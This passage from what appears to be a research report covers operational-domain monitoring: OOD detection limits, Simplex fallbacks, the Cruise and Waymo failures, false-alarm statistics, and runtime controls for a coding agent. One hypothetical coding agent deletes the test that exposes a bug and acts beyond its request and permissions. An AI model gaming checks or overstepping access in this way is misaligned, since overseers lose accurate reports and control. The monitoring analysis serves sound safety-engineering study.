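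Removing the overlap is not enough. If a thousand runway photographs show no snow, snow may lie outside the domain, or it may belong to the domain and have been missed by chance. The photographs are the same in both cases, so any method that learns from them alone must treat snow the same way in both and will be wrong in one. More photographs without snow make a chance omission less likely if snow is common, but some other rare condition will always remain in doubt.

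Fang and colleagues had proved a version of this result for limited classes of detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended it to detectors of any form in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The extended result holds even if the developer may collect as much data as each case requires, with no limit fixed in advance.

Detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions. The simplest is that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. With training images of brightness 40, 44 and 60 and a $\tau$ of 5, it accepts values from 35 to 49 and from 55 to 65. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can lie that close to a familiar one. It rejects an image of brightness 52 even if that image is familiar, but such false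 alarms become rarer with more training images. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the probability of familiar inputs changes only gradually. Familiar inputs must then become rare near the boundary between the two, so a detector that places that boundary slightly wrong misclassifies few of them.

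These results explain how detectors can do well in published tests despite the impossibility proofs. Many tests use unfamiliar images with obviously different content or style, which probably leaves a wide gap. The gap is much narrower for a runway at dusk, because the light fades gradually from permitted to forbidden conditions.

Developers cannot tell from the familiar data how wide the gap is. In the brightness example, if some unfamiliar images have a brightness of 47, the monitor accepts them, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the training data. The developer has to set $\tau$ using knowledge of the task, such as how dark a runway can get before its markings disappear. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect one to work everywhere.

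The proofs show that no detector can be guaranteed to catch arbitrary unfamiliar data, but they don't rule out detectors for specific conditions such as night, fog or a covered lens. A developer who tests a detector on those three conditions cannot assume it will work as well for smoke or a runway under repair. An applicant answering EASA's objective DA-02, which calls for requirements on out-of-distribution detection, can therefore justify a claim about named kinds of input that differ from the training data by a stated margin, but no amount of training data from inside the domain would justify a claim about all other inputs.

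## What happens after the alarm, and how reliable it must be

A detector only raises an alarm. To keep people safe, a fallback must then take over in time and work in the conditions that triggered the alarm. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller they can't fully verify with a simpler one they can.

### A trusted function behind an untrusted one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. If a collision is imminent, the system overrides whoever is flying and performs a fixed roll and pull-up. Engineers can verify this one manoeuvre thoroughly, but they could never do the same for every decision a pilot or a neural network makes.

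The standards organisation ASTM has published a version of this design for drones as F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It allows the main "complex function" to be unassured, meaning that nobody has shown that it meets the usual aviation standards, but requires the parts around it to be assured. The air taxi in this example uses a neural network to look for people on its landing site, as DLR's drone did.

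| Part | Job | In the air taxi | Assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main task | Network that looks for people | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for consistency | Compares altitude from two sensors | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects a crossed limit and chooses the response | Checks altitude, speed and camera angle | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output of the chosen function | Blocks the network's "clear to land" | Yes |
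| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Breaks off the landing and flies to another site | Yes |

A developer can then use a network, or a part made for cars, that could not pass the usual checks on aviation software. Updating the network after certification also requires fewer changes to the approval. In return, the developer must show that the other four parts are enough. ASTM counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Fog is therefore not covered for an air taxi that detects it perfectly but has too little fuel to reach another landing site.

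The monitor in F3269 checks the complex function's outputs or the aircraft's behaviour. This suits a flight controller, because the monitor can prevent a crash without a definition of the ODD and without determining whether fog or a software error caused the descent. Checking outputs is not enough for a network that detects people on a landing site, because "no people on the landing site" is a normal output even when it is wrong. Torens and colleagues therefore extended the design to check the network's inputs against its ODD and its training data.

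### The alarm has to leave enough time

The fallback can prevent harm only if

$$T_{\text{harm}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{switch}} + T_{\text{recover}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the problem until harm occurs if nothing intervenes. The terms on the right are the times needed to detect the problem, hand over control and reach a safe state.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes how Simplex designs meet this condition. Engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can always keep the system safe, and make the system switch to that controller at the region's edge. ASTM likewise separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, so the threshold has to lie some way inside the limit.

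Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. The monitor needs 0.5 seconds to detect this and the switch 0.1 seconds, and the recovery function brakes at 3 m/s². The drone needs

$$15 \times 0.6 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 9 + 37.5 = 46.5\ \text{m}$$

to stop, so the threshold must be at least 46.5 m inside the edge. If the designers reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for two seconds of consistent readings, the distance grows to 69 m. A filter that makes alarms more trustworthy therefore also makes the usable area smaller.

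The calculation is harder for most domain exits, because nobody knows exactly how long a camera-based system can continue safely in fog, for example. It is also harder when the fallback is a person. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. Under Regulation 157, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre after ten seconds. A driver who responds within that time may therefore still be steering badly after the system has switched off.

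### Cruise: a fallback that caused harm

An aircraft with enough fuel can usually climb away from danger. A car has no equally safe default, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over.

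Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from the external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The human-driven car hits the pedestrian |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
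| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip makes the car begin to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise, the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its software responded to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane but did not detect this because of an error in its map. If its wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 30 m.

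The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so the case belongs under SOTIF. The car did what it was designed to do after a side impact, but that was the wrong response in this situation. Koopman points out that the name "minimal risk condition" sounds safer than its definition, which requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't require the manoeuvre leading to that stop to be safe.

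The remote staff could not intervene in time, because the car waited only 0.05 seconds before moving again and was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move after it had probably hit a pedestrian and lost track of her.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise told regulators that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations. Staying put would clearly have been better in this case, but a general rule of staying put leaves stationary cars in traffic, which caused a different kind of failure in the same city two years later.

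### Waymo: one fallback for hundreds of vehicles

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the company had designed for this situation. But a car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and it then waited for an answer.

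In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how this went wrong. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

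Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's vehicles spent some time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of these stops were at dark signals and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The city's account, published by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count each stop as a separate car.

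Most of the cars' decisions that day were sound. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The harm came from cars that were stopped in the wrong place. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

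Emergency staff also depended on Waymo's human support, which was overloaded too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. A California law set a 30-second limit on the wait for such calls from 1 July 2026.

KQED also reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. That can be plenty when cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so that 70 operators can answer 140 a minute, and each car drives for three minutes between requests. A hundred cars would make at most 33 requests a minute and would hardly wait at all. If 829 cars shared the same 140 answers, each would get one every

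$$\frac{829}{140} \approx 5.9\ \text{minutes}$$

and would spend about 2.9 of those minutes waiting. (The service and driving times are invented.) A test with one car, or with a hundred, would not have revealed the problem.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars' design was also part of the problem, because it made them depend on an answer that might not come. A car that stops in an intersection may not be in a safe place. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that such stops show why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a "floor", a minimum that a car has to meet.

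Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. These changes address power cuts, but on 4 July 2026 heavy traffic after a fireworks display left dozens of Waymo vehicles stranded in the Presidio, a San Francisco park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). To know whether its fallback can cope, a company has to test it against many simultaneous requests, whatever their cause.

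### Why most alarms can be false

Every unnecessary alarm uses up some of the fallback's capacity, and there can be many of them even when the monitor seems accurate. Divide a system's operation into 100,000 intervals, of which 100 contain a real exit. A monitor catches 95% of the exits and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other intervals:

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \qquad\qquad 99{,}900 \times 0.01 = 999$$

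Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The monitor raises a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary intervals, but ordinary intervals outnumber exits 999 to 1. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

Whether it is enough for 9% of alarms to be real depends on what the system does after an alarm. There are about 10.5 false alarms for each real one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile only if handling a real exit prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback causes. A recorder that saves a few extra images easily meets this condition, but a car that stops in a motorway lane, or a retinal program whose refusals send patients on long journeys, might not.

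The length of an interval also matters. If each interval lasts one second, the 999 false alarms occur within 28 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If each lasts a minute, there is about one every 100 minutes. A 1% false-alarm rate is therefore meaningless without the interval. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating the probability of at least one false alarm in a whole safe output. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 60 independent steps, that probability is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%.

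A false-alarm rate measured before release may also fail to hold afterwards. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by learned models. One monitor was good at ranking failures above successes, and its threshold was set for 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 26.5%. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet the paper estimated that intervening on its alarms was still worse overall than not intervening. A low false-alarm rate doesn't help much if the alarms come too late for intervention to improve the outcome.

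The same study shows that a high test score can be misleading. All 262 failed runs in its data reached the 220-step limit, so a long run was very likely to be a failure. A score based on the number of steps since the robot last made progress seemed to separate failures from successes almost perfectly, at 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Correcting for run length lowered this to 0.637.

### How many exits it takes to prove a miss rate

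False alarms are at least easy to count, because each one leaves a record. Showing that a monitor rarely misses an exit takes far more evidence. Suppose it has faced $n$ independent exits and caught them all. If its true miss rate is $p$, the probability of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

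A perfect record over 30 exits is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 exits without a miss.

For a dangerous system, 1% may be far too high. Say a vehicle leaves its domain once every 100 hours, or 0.01 times an hour, and a regulator allows one unhandled exit per 10 million hours. The monitor may then miss at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.01} = 10^{-5}$$

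or 1 exit in 100,000, and showing this takes about 300,000 exits. At one exit every 100 hours, that means 30 million hours of driving, which is more than 3,400 years for one vehicle and about three and a half years for a thousand vehicles that never stop. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 474,000 exits.

Developers can save time by staging exits on a test track or in simulation. However, 300,000 images from one fog bank do not count as 300,000 independent exits, and simulated fog is good evidence only if it affects the camera as real fog does. The result also covers only the kinds of exit the developers chose to stage.

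The fallback can also fail after a correct alarm, leaving the exit unhandled. If it fails in 1% of cases, even a perfect monitor leaves one unhandled exit per 10,000 hours, a thousand times the permitted rate. The Cruise crash and the Waymo jams both involved failures of this kind. A developer who spends years improving the detector but tests the stopping manoeuvre only a few dozen times is putting effort in the wrong place.

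Keeping vehicles in the depot when snow is forecast reduces the burden because they leave their domain less often. The burden also falls if the regulator limits harm instead of unhandled exits. If only one unhandled exit in 100 leads to harm, the permitted miss rate rises to 1 in 1,000 and the number of exits needed falls to 3,000. But the developer then needs evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which may be just as hard to obtain.

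### When monitor and model fail together

Using two monitors seems to require the least testing. If each misses 1 exit in 316 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same exit about once in 100,000 exits. Demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 316 takes only about 950 exits for each monitor.

The saving depends entirely on the monitors missing exits independently. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a dirty lens, that makes both fail. Both monitors then miss the same exit at least once in every 3,160 exits, about 32 times as often as permitted. Measuring the joint miss rate directly would again take 300,000 exits, so developers have to support a claim of independence mainly through the design, by showing that the monitors share no sensor, training data, map or power supply.

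Even completely independent monitors don't reduce both kinds of error at once. The table applies two rules to a pair of them, each as good as the monitor in the false-alarm example.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Exits caught out of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 other intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 95 | 999 |
| Either of two monitors | 99.75 | 1,988 |
| Both monitors | 90.25 | 10 |

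If the two monitors always made the same mistakes, every row would show 95 and 999, and the second one would add nothing.

A monitor also needs to be independent of the model it watches. In the Cruise crash, the software that diagnosed the impact relied on object tracking from just before it. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, so the tracking was poor and the diagnosis was wrong. The collision had degraded the information the software needed to recognise it as unusual. The car finally stopped because of a signal from a spinning wheel, which did not depend on cameras or lidar. The signal showed that the car was not moving as it should, although it did not identify a trapped person.

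ASTM's input manager works on a similar principle. It compares independently measured quantities using known models of how they should behave together. If a barometer shows an aircraft descending at 5 m/s while a radar altimeter over flat ground shows a constant height, one of the instruments must be wrong, and the system can detect the error without identifying its cause.

Using different sensors for the model and the monitor doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. The same team may have written the requirements for both and forgotten the same condition in each. The fallback can also share a weakness with the model. For example, a car might detect fog with a separate sensor but still rely on its fogged camera to steer to the hard shoulder. A pilot who climbs away in fog doesn't need the landing aid's camera, which is one reason the aid's fallback is stronger than the car's.

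### Arguing safety outside the domain

SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, sets out how to put all this into a safety case. It splits the argument between operation inside the defined domain and operation outside it. As under UL 4600, excluding a condition from the domain is not enough. The developer has to support the claim that it "remains sufficiently safe" there with three further claims:

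- The system is aware when it is leaving the domain.
- It follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside.
- It stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

One of the guidance's examples is a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. When heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow, there is no clear point at which the robot should stop. For the first claim, the developer would have to choose a proxy for snow, such as rain below 3 °C (an invented figure), and show that it triggers the alarm early enough. Hawkins and colleagues accept that perfect recognition is impossible and recommend a margin inside the real limits, like the one on DLR's drone.

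The strategy for the second claim depends on the conditions outside the operating domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car can't change the weather. A drone blown out to sea should not make its usual emergency landing. The developer therefore has to describe the conditions outside the domain and analyse what could go wrong in them. The Cruise car would probably have handled its pullover differently if this analysis had included the case of a person under the car.

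The third claim covers problems that a simple "detect and stop" design overlooks. Sleet that keeps turning to snow and back could switch the robot on and off every few minutes. An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width could repeatedly hand control to its crew, sometimes when they are not ready. To prevent this, the guidance suggests keeping the system in its "outside" state for a minimum time. It also warns that crews who rarely take over lose their skills, and that a person who misunderstands a safe manoeuvre may override it and make the situation worse.

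SACE also covers cases in which the system detects an exit but the exit is not handled, for example because no operator is available. It accepts that continuing autonomously may then be the safest option. A developer who followed this closely would have had to consider what a Waymo car should do at a dark traffic signal when no operator responds.

The guidance takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so it doesn't specify whether a miss rate of 1% or 1 in 100,000 is acceptable. It covers individual systems before release and leaves their management in service to other guidance, so it largely excludes problems such as the queue that forms when hundreds of cars request help. Hawkins and colleagues also concede that developers can analyse only the conditions outside the operating domain that they can imagine. According to Koopman, the investigation into the Cruise crash recorded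 that staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

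## What the sector rules rely on, and whether general-purpose agents have it

The road, aviation and medical rules divide up the work of noticing and handling an exit differently.

| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary | The manufacturer, within minimum conditions that UN Regulation 157 sets for lane keeping systems | The developer, who proposes an OD and an ODD for EASA to examine | The manufacturer, by stating the intended use |
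| Who must notice an exit | The driver at level 2, the vehicle from level 3 upwards | The system and the pilot during a flight, the developer across many flights | Mainly the clinic and the manufacturer, and the device if its risk analysis calls for it |
| What they watch | Road type, weather, sensor range, the driver's availability | Ranges and distributions of inputs, limits on outputs, confidence | Quality of the input, suitability of the patient, performance after release |
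| What happens next | A demand to take over and then a stop, or a stop without a demand if there is no driver | A warning or a record, with any further response left to the safety assessment | No result, a referral, a cautious dose, or a correction by the manufacturer |
| How binding the duty is | Law where the UN or EU approval rules apply, otherwise voluntary standards | Guidance and proposed specifications | Law on reporting and, in the EU, on risk control and monitoring, but no general duty for the device to detect exits |

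Most of these differences come from how much time there is to respond, whether a competent person is present, and how easy the domain is to measure, more than from the sector itself. For example, a retinal program and an insulin pump fall under the same medical device law. The program can leave much of the checking to the clinic because a patient without a result can come back next week, but the pump has to check its own readings because a sleeping user could receive a dangerous dose within the hour.

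In the road rules, the duty to notice a domain exit shifts from the driver to the system between level 2 and level 4. How specific a rule can be depends partly on what can be measured. Regulation 157 can require a sensor range of 150 m at 130 km/h because an assessor can measure it. No image check can detect pregnancy, so the retinal program relies on staff to ask patients. EASA's objective on monitoring distributions creates a duty, but there is no agreed way to do the measuring.

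By this reasoning, an AI agent that acts within seconds while nobody is watching should itself detect when it leaves its operating domain, if that domain can be measured at all.

### Conditions for useful exit detection

The earlier cases suggest six conditions. Each row of the table gives an example of what happens when one of them is missing.

| Condition | Example without it |
|---|---|
| A boundary stated in advance | The take-off model's ODD had no temperature limit, so a check of its limits could not detect unusually warm air |
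| A signal that reveals the exit | A retinal photograph does not show that the patient is pregnant |
| Time to act | A car at 130 km/h reaches missing lane markings 4.2 seconds after detecting them, but has to give the driver ten |
| A safe state | Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while it was pulling over to stop |
| A competent receiver | Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals for remote workers who could not answer fast enough |
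| A system that stays as tested | A medical device built on another company's model can change when that company updates the model |

An alarm requires a stated boundary and a signal for detecting when the system leaves it. The alarm does little to prevent harm unless there is also enough time to respond, a safe state to reach, and a competent fallback, either a person or a simpler controller, to take over. If the system changes after testing, the evidence for both the boundary and the monitor may no longer apply.

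### A coding agent measured against the conditions

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model plus software that lets it act in a loop. At each step the model either calls a tool or replies in text, and the tool's output influences what the model does next. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes command-line coding agents as general-purpose because they can edit files, execute commands and use the internet.

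Suppose a company gives such an agent access to its code repository and its cloud account. The account holds a staging system for testing and the production system that customers use. An engineer tells the agent that some invoices are off by a cent and asks it to fix the problem.

**A stated boundary** exists only in part. The company has a list of access rights and the engineer has written a sentence or two, but probably nobody has written down which kinds of code the agent can repair reliably.

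**Signals** from an agent are better than those from a car in one respect. Every file change and cloud request is digital, so software can record it exactly, whereas fog or a dirty lens can degrade a car's sensor data. But the log of a wrong repair can look the same as the log of a correct one.

The **time** between an action and its effect varies widely. An edit on a separate branch (a working copy of the code) affects no customer until someone merges it into the main version, which may be hours later. A request to delete a production database may take effect in under a second, so a monitor that checks afterwards would be too late to prevent it. Software can pause an agent between steps, which nobody can do to an aircraft on approach. If each check takes half a second, checking every action in advance adds only 100 seconds to a 200-step task.

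**A safe state** is easy to reach while the agent has changed only a code branch, because the company can discard it. It is harder to reach when the agent is halfway through converting a million stored invoices to a new format. If the agent stops there, the database contains both formats, and the billing program may fail on one of them.

**A competent receiver** may be available, since the engineer can read code. But people often hand over a task because they don't know that part of the code or don't have time for it, which also makes them poor judges of an alarm. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little.

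**A system that stays as tested** is the condition the agent most clearly fails. The supplier can replace the model, and the company can change the agent's instructions and tools. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) includes memories of past experiences among the material an agent draws on, so an agent with memory can change even if its model is frozen. EASA's Issue 02 does not cover models that keep learning after approval, and a growing memory causes much the same problem. The repository also changes, partly through the agent's own work.

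The same paper contrasts conventional software, which follows fixed logic, with an agent whose reasoning is probabilistic. One successful test therefore proves less than it would for a frozen image network. If an agent completes a particular task correctly in 90% of runs, it will probably pass a single test, but the chance of at least one failure in ten independent runs is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

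### Permission, task and reliability

For the coding agent, "leaving the domain" can mean accessing or changing something without permission, doing something the engineer did not ask for, or attempting something it cannot do reliably. These boundaries are largely independent, as some possible actions in the invoice task show.

| Action | Permitted? | Asked for? | Within reliable ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
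| Corrects the rounding of euro amounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the test that exposes the error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rounds Kuwaiti dinars to two decimal places | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrects old invoices in the production database | No | Unclear | Unknown |

The dinar divides into 1,000 fils, so it needs three decimal places. The third action therefore creates a new error, even though the agent is trying to do what the engineer wanted.

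The boundaries also differ in the information a monitor needs. *AgentSpec* (2025), which proposes a way to enforce customisable rules on running agents, treats a run as a chain in which each action takes the agent from one state to the next. Let $\tau$ be the whole run, $a_i$ the action at step $i$, $\Pi$ the set of permitted actions, $u$ the user's request and $r$ the success rate the company requires.

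| Boundary | Condition for staying inside | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Every action $a_i$ belongs to $\Pi$ | The next action, and sometimes earlier ones |
| Task | The run $\tau$ does what $u$ asks and no more | The whole run and the meaning of the request |
| Reliability | $P(\text{correct result} \mid \text{kind of task}) \ge r$ | Results from many similar runs |

#### Permission can be checked by rule

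Before each cloud request, a program can check whether the target belongs to the production system and block the request if it would write or delete anything there. This doesn't require working out the agent's reasons. The program should run where requests enter the cloud account, because an agent with a command line can request the same deletion in many ways.

The rule depends on an accurate list. If someone labels a production database as staging, the check will let the agent delete it. The engineers who write the list also have to trace the indirect effects of each permitted action. For example, many companies automatically deploy whatever reaches the main branch, so permission to merge there is in practice permission to change production. Tracing these effects takes work, but it is ordinary security engineering and requires no theory of what the model is doing.

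#### The task can be checked in part

The company can turn some of the engineer's request into rules. A repair to invoices should change files in the billing folder, leave existing tests in place and create no new cloud resources. These rules would catch the deleted test.

They would also produce both false alarms and missed detections. If the fault is in a currency library that several programs share, the correct repair lies outside the billing folder and causes a false alarm. If the agent needlessly redesigns the whole tax calculation inside the folder, the rule about files doesn't detect it.

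The remaining question is whether the engineer meant "fix this" to include correcting invoices that customers have already received. The engineer can answer that, and a second language model can guess, but a fixed rule cannot settle it. The manufacturer of a medical device such as a retinal program states its intended use once, before release, and a regulator reads it. A coding agent's user, by contrast, writes a new purpose for every run, often in one sentence, after all the testing is over.

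#### Reliability needs evidence of performance

No single run can show that the agent has crossed the reliability boundary, because reliability is a frequency. The company has to test the agent on many tasks whose correct results it knows. Suppose it replays 300 past repairs to its billing code and the agent gets 285 right, or 95%. In this invented example, the success rate differs by currency.

| Currencies in the task | Repairs | Correct | Success rate |
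|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimal places | 280 | 279 | 99.6% |
| Any other number | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 300 | 285 | 95% |

Once someone has found this pattern, the company can write a rule that sends any task involving dinars or yen to an engineer. A program can then check part of the reliability boundary, because evidence of performance showed where that part lies. But someone had to think of sorting by currency, and sorting by programming language or file length might have revealed nothing.

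This is harder for agents than for most older systems because agents' abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that these abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering, but calls their profile "jagged" compared with humans'. An engineer who repairs a hard fault can usually be trusted with an easy one, but that inference is less safe for an agent.

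One possible source of evidence is what aviation calls "shadow operations", in which a system runs to collect real-world data. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 allows them, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. A company could similarly let its agent attempt live tasks, compare the agent's repairs with its engineers', and use only the engineers'. This costs money because the agent saves nobody any time during the trial.

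Independent checking of the results can reduce how much evidence the company needs about the agent itself. EASA takes this view of AI tools in approved aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but otherwise it needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A test suite that includes no dinar amounts does not fully verify a change to currency code, and checking a deletion in production afterwards is too late, because the deletion cannot be undone at will.

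### General-purpose AI in EASA's draft and the AI Act

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes EASA's draft Proposed Issue 03 as covering AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Today's large language models are in scope, but artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do anything, is outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". According to the essay, the draft also cautiously leaves room for off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance.

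So a broad model can still have an operational domain if the developer gives it a narrow job. For a language model that summarises maintenance reports for mechanics, the domain could be reports in English about one type of aircraft. It would be hard to define a domain for the same model if it were sold as an assistant for any task an airline might have.

Because engineers cannot trace a learned model's behaviour back to requirements, EASA uses the OD and ODD as what the essay calls a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output arose inside the declared conditions, rather than showing which requirement produced it. An agent without a declared domain lacks traceability and cannot use this proxy in its place.

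The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to an operational design domain is a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". It also defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so a provider who states no particular purpose has nothing definite to measure performance against.

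The Act instead defines a general-purpose model by its breadth, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Capability-based rules apply whatever the model is doing, so they do not give it a domain that it could leave.

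The coding agent is a system built on such a model, so how the Act treats it depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components in transport among its examples of high-risk uses. Repairing invoices resembles none of these, so the Act's recording and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems would probably not apply. They could apply if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants whose CVs are stored in its cloud account.

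Whether the supplier is responsible for that use depends heavily on how it describes the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system presented as broadly applicable, without consistent limits, also counts as intended for high-risk uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding CV ranking in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted that use. But if the supplier limits the agent to software maintenance in all its materials and the company uses it to rank applicants, the company may take on a provider's obligations.

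The law firm Gowling WLG reads the draft as classifying connected AI systems as one system, so a supplier could not avoid a classification by splitting the ranking between several agents.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and the obligations for uses such as CV sorting now start on 2 December 2027. The guidelines still give suppliers a reason to write down a clear boundary, which is the first condition for exit detection. But they cover only classification, so they leave open whether the agent itself must notice when a user crosses that boundary.

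### Proposals to give agents an operating domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the ODD directly from vehicles to AI systems in general, including models that handle several kinds of data. It argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where and how people will use it, so designers and deployers don't know the limits beyond which the system stops behaving as intended. The paper offers a list of categories as a starting point for each organisation to adapt to its own deployment.

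*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) is more specific. It defines an "agent operational envelope" whose components include:

- the actions that the agent has authority to perform
- the subject areas in which it may reason
- safety properties that must hold in every run
- regulatory rules that limit its decisions.

A formal description of the industry's concepts is then used to generate test scenarios. The result is a certificate that software can verify and that ties the evidence to one version of the agent. For the invoice agent, the envelope might permit edits to billing code, restrict reasoning to billing, require that the books always balance, and apply tax law to every change. Because a new version would need new evidence, the certificate addresses the problem of systems changing after testing, but only if changes to memory and tools count as new versions.

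*Agentic Problem Frames* proposes building more of the boundary into the agent's surroundings. The agent works from a "designed domain" of manuals, facts and past experience, which helps turn a vague request into a specific one, and a separate stage handles verification and approval. This could narrow the gap between what the engineer wrote and what the agent does. A manual that says how many decimal places each currency needs might have prevented the dinar error, but supplying information does not provide a way to detect when the agent lacks it.

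The main objection is that nobody can enumerate an open-ended domain. Even with only ten possible actions at each of 40 steps, there are $10^{40}$ possible runs, and a real agent can write any command rather than choosing from a fixed list. Each tool's output also affects the agent's later actions, so the agent partly creates the situations it encounters.

Taken literally, this objection would also apply to cars and aircraft, since nobody can enumerate every traffic scene or every image of a runway. An ODD limits only a few parameters, such as rain and speed, because engineers have good reason to think that these determine how hard the driving is. ISO 34503 applies the same idea by letting developers treat unlisted attributes as harmless, provided they validate that assumption.

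The stronger version of the objection is that nobody has a comparable list for general-purpose agents. People know from a century of driving that fog is difficult. They have no comparable experience from which to learn that an agent's success at a repair depends on the number of decimal places in a currency, or on a misleading comment in an old file. For an agent that accepts any task, nearly every condition would be unlisted and therefore assumed harmless. The envelope proposals can define permissions precisely, but their "subject areas" are a poor guide to where the agent is reliable, because both a good and a bad repair can fall within billing.

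### A narrow domain and what it costs

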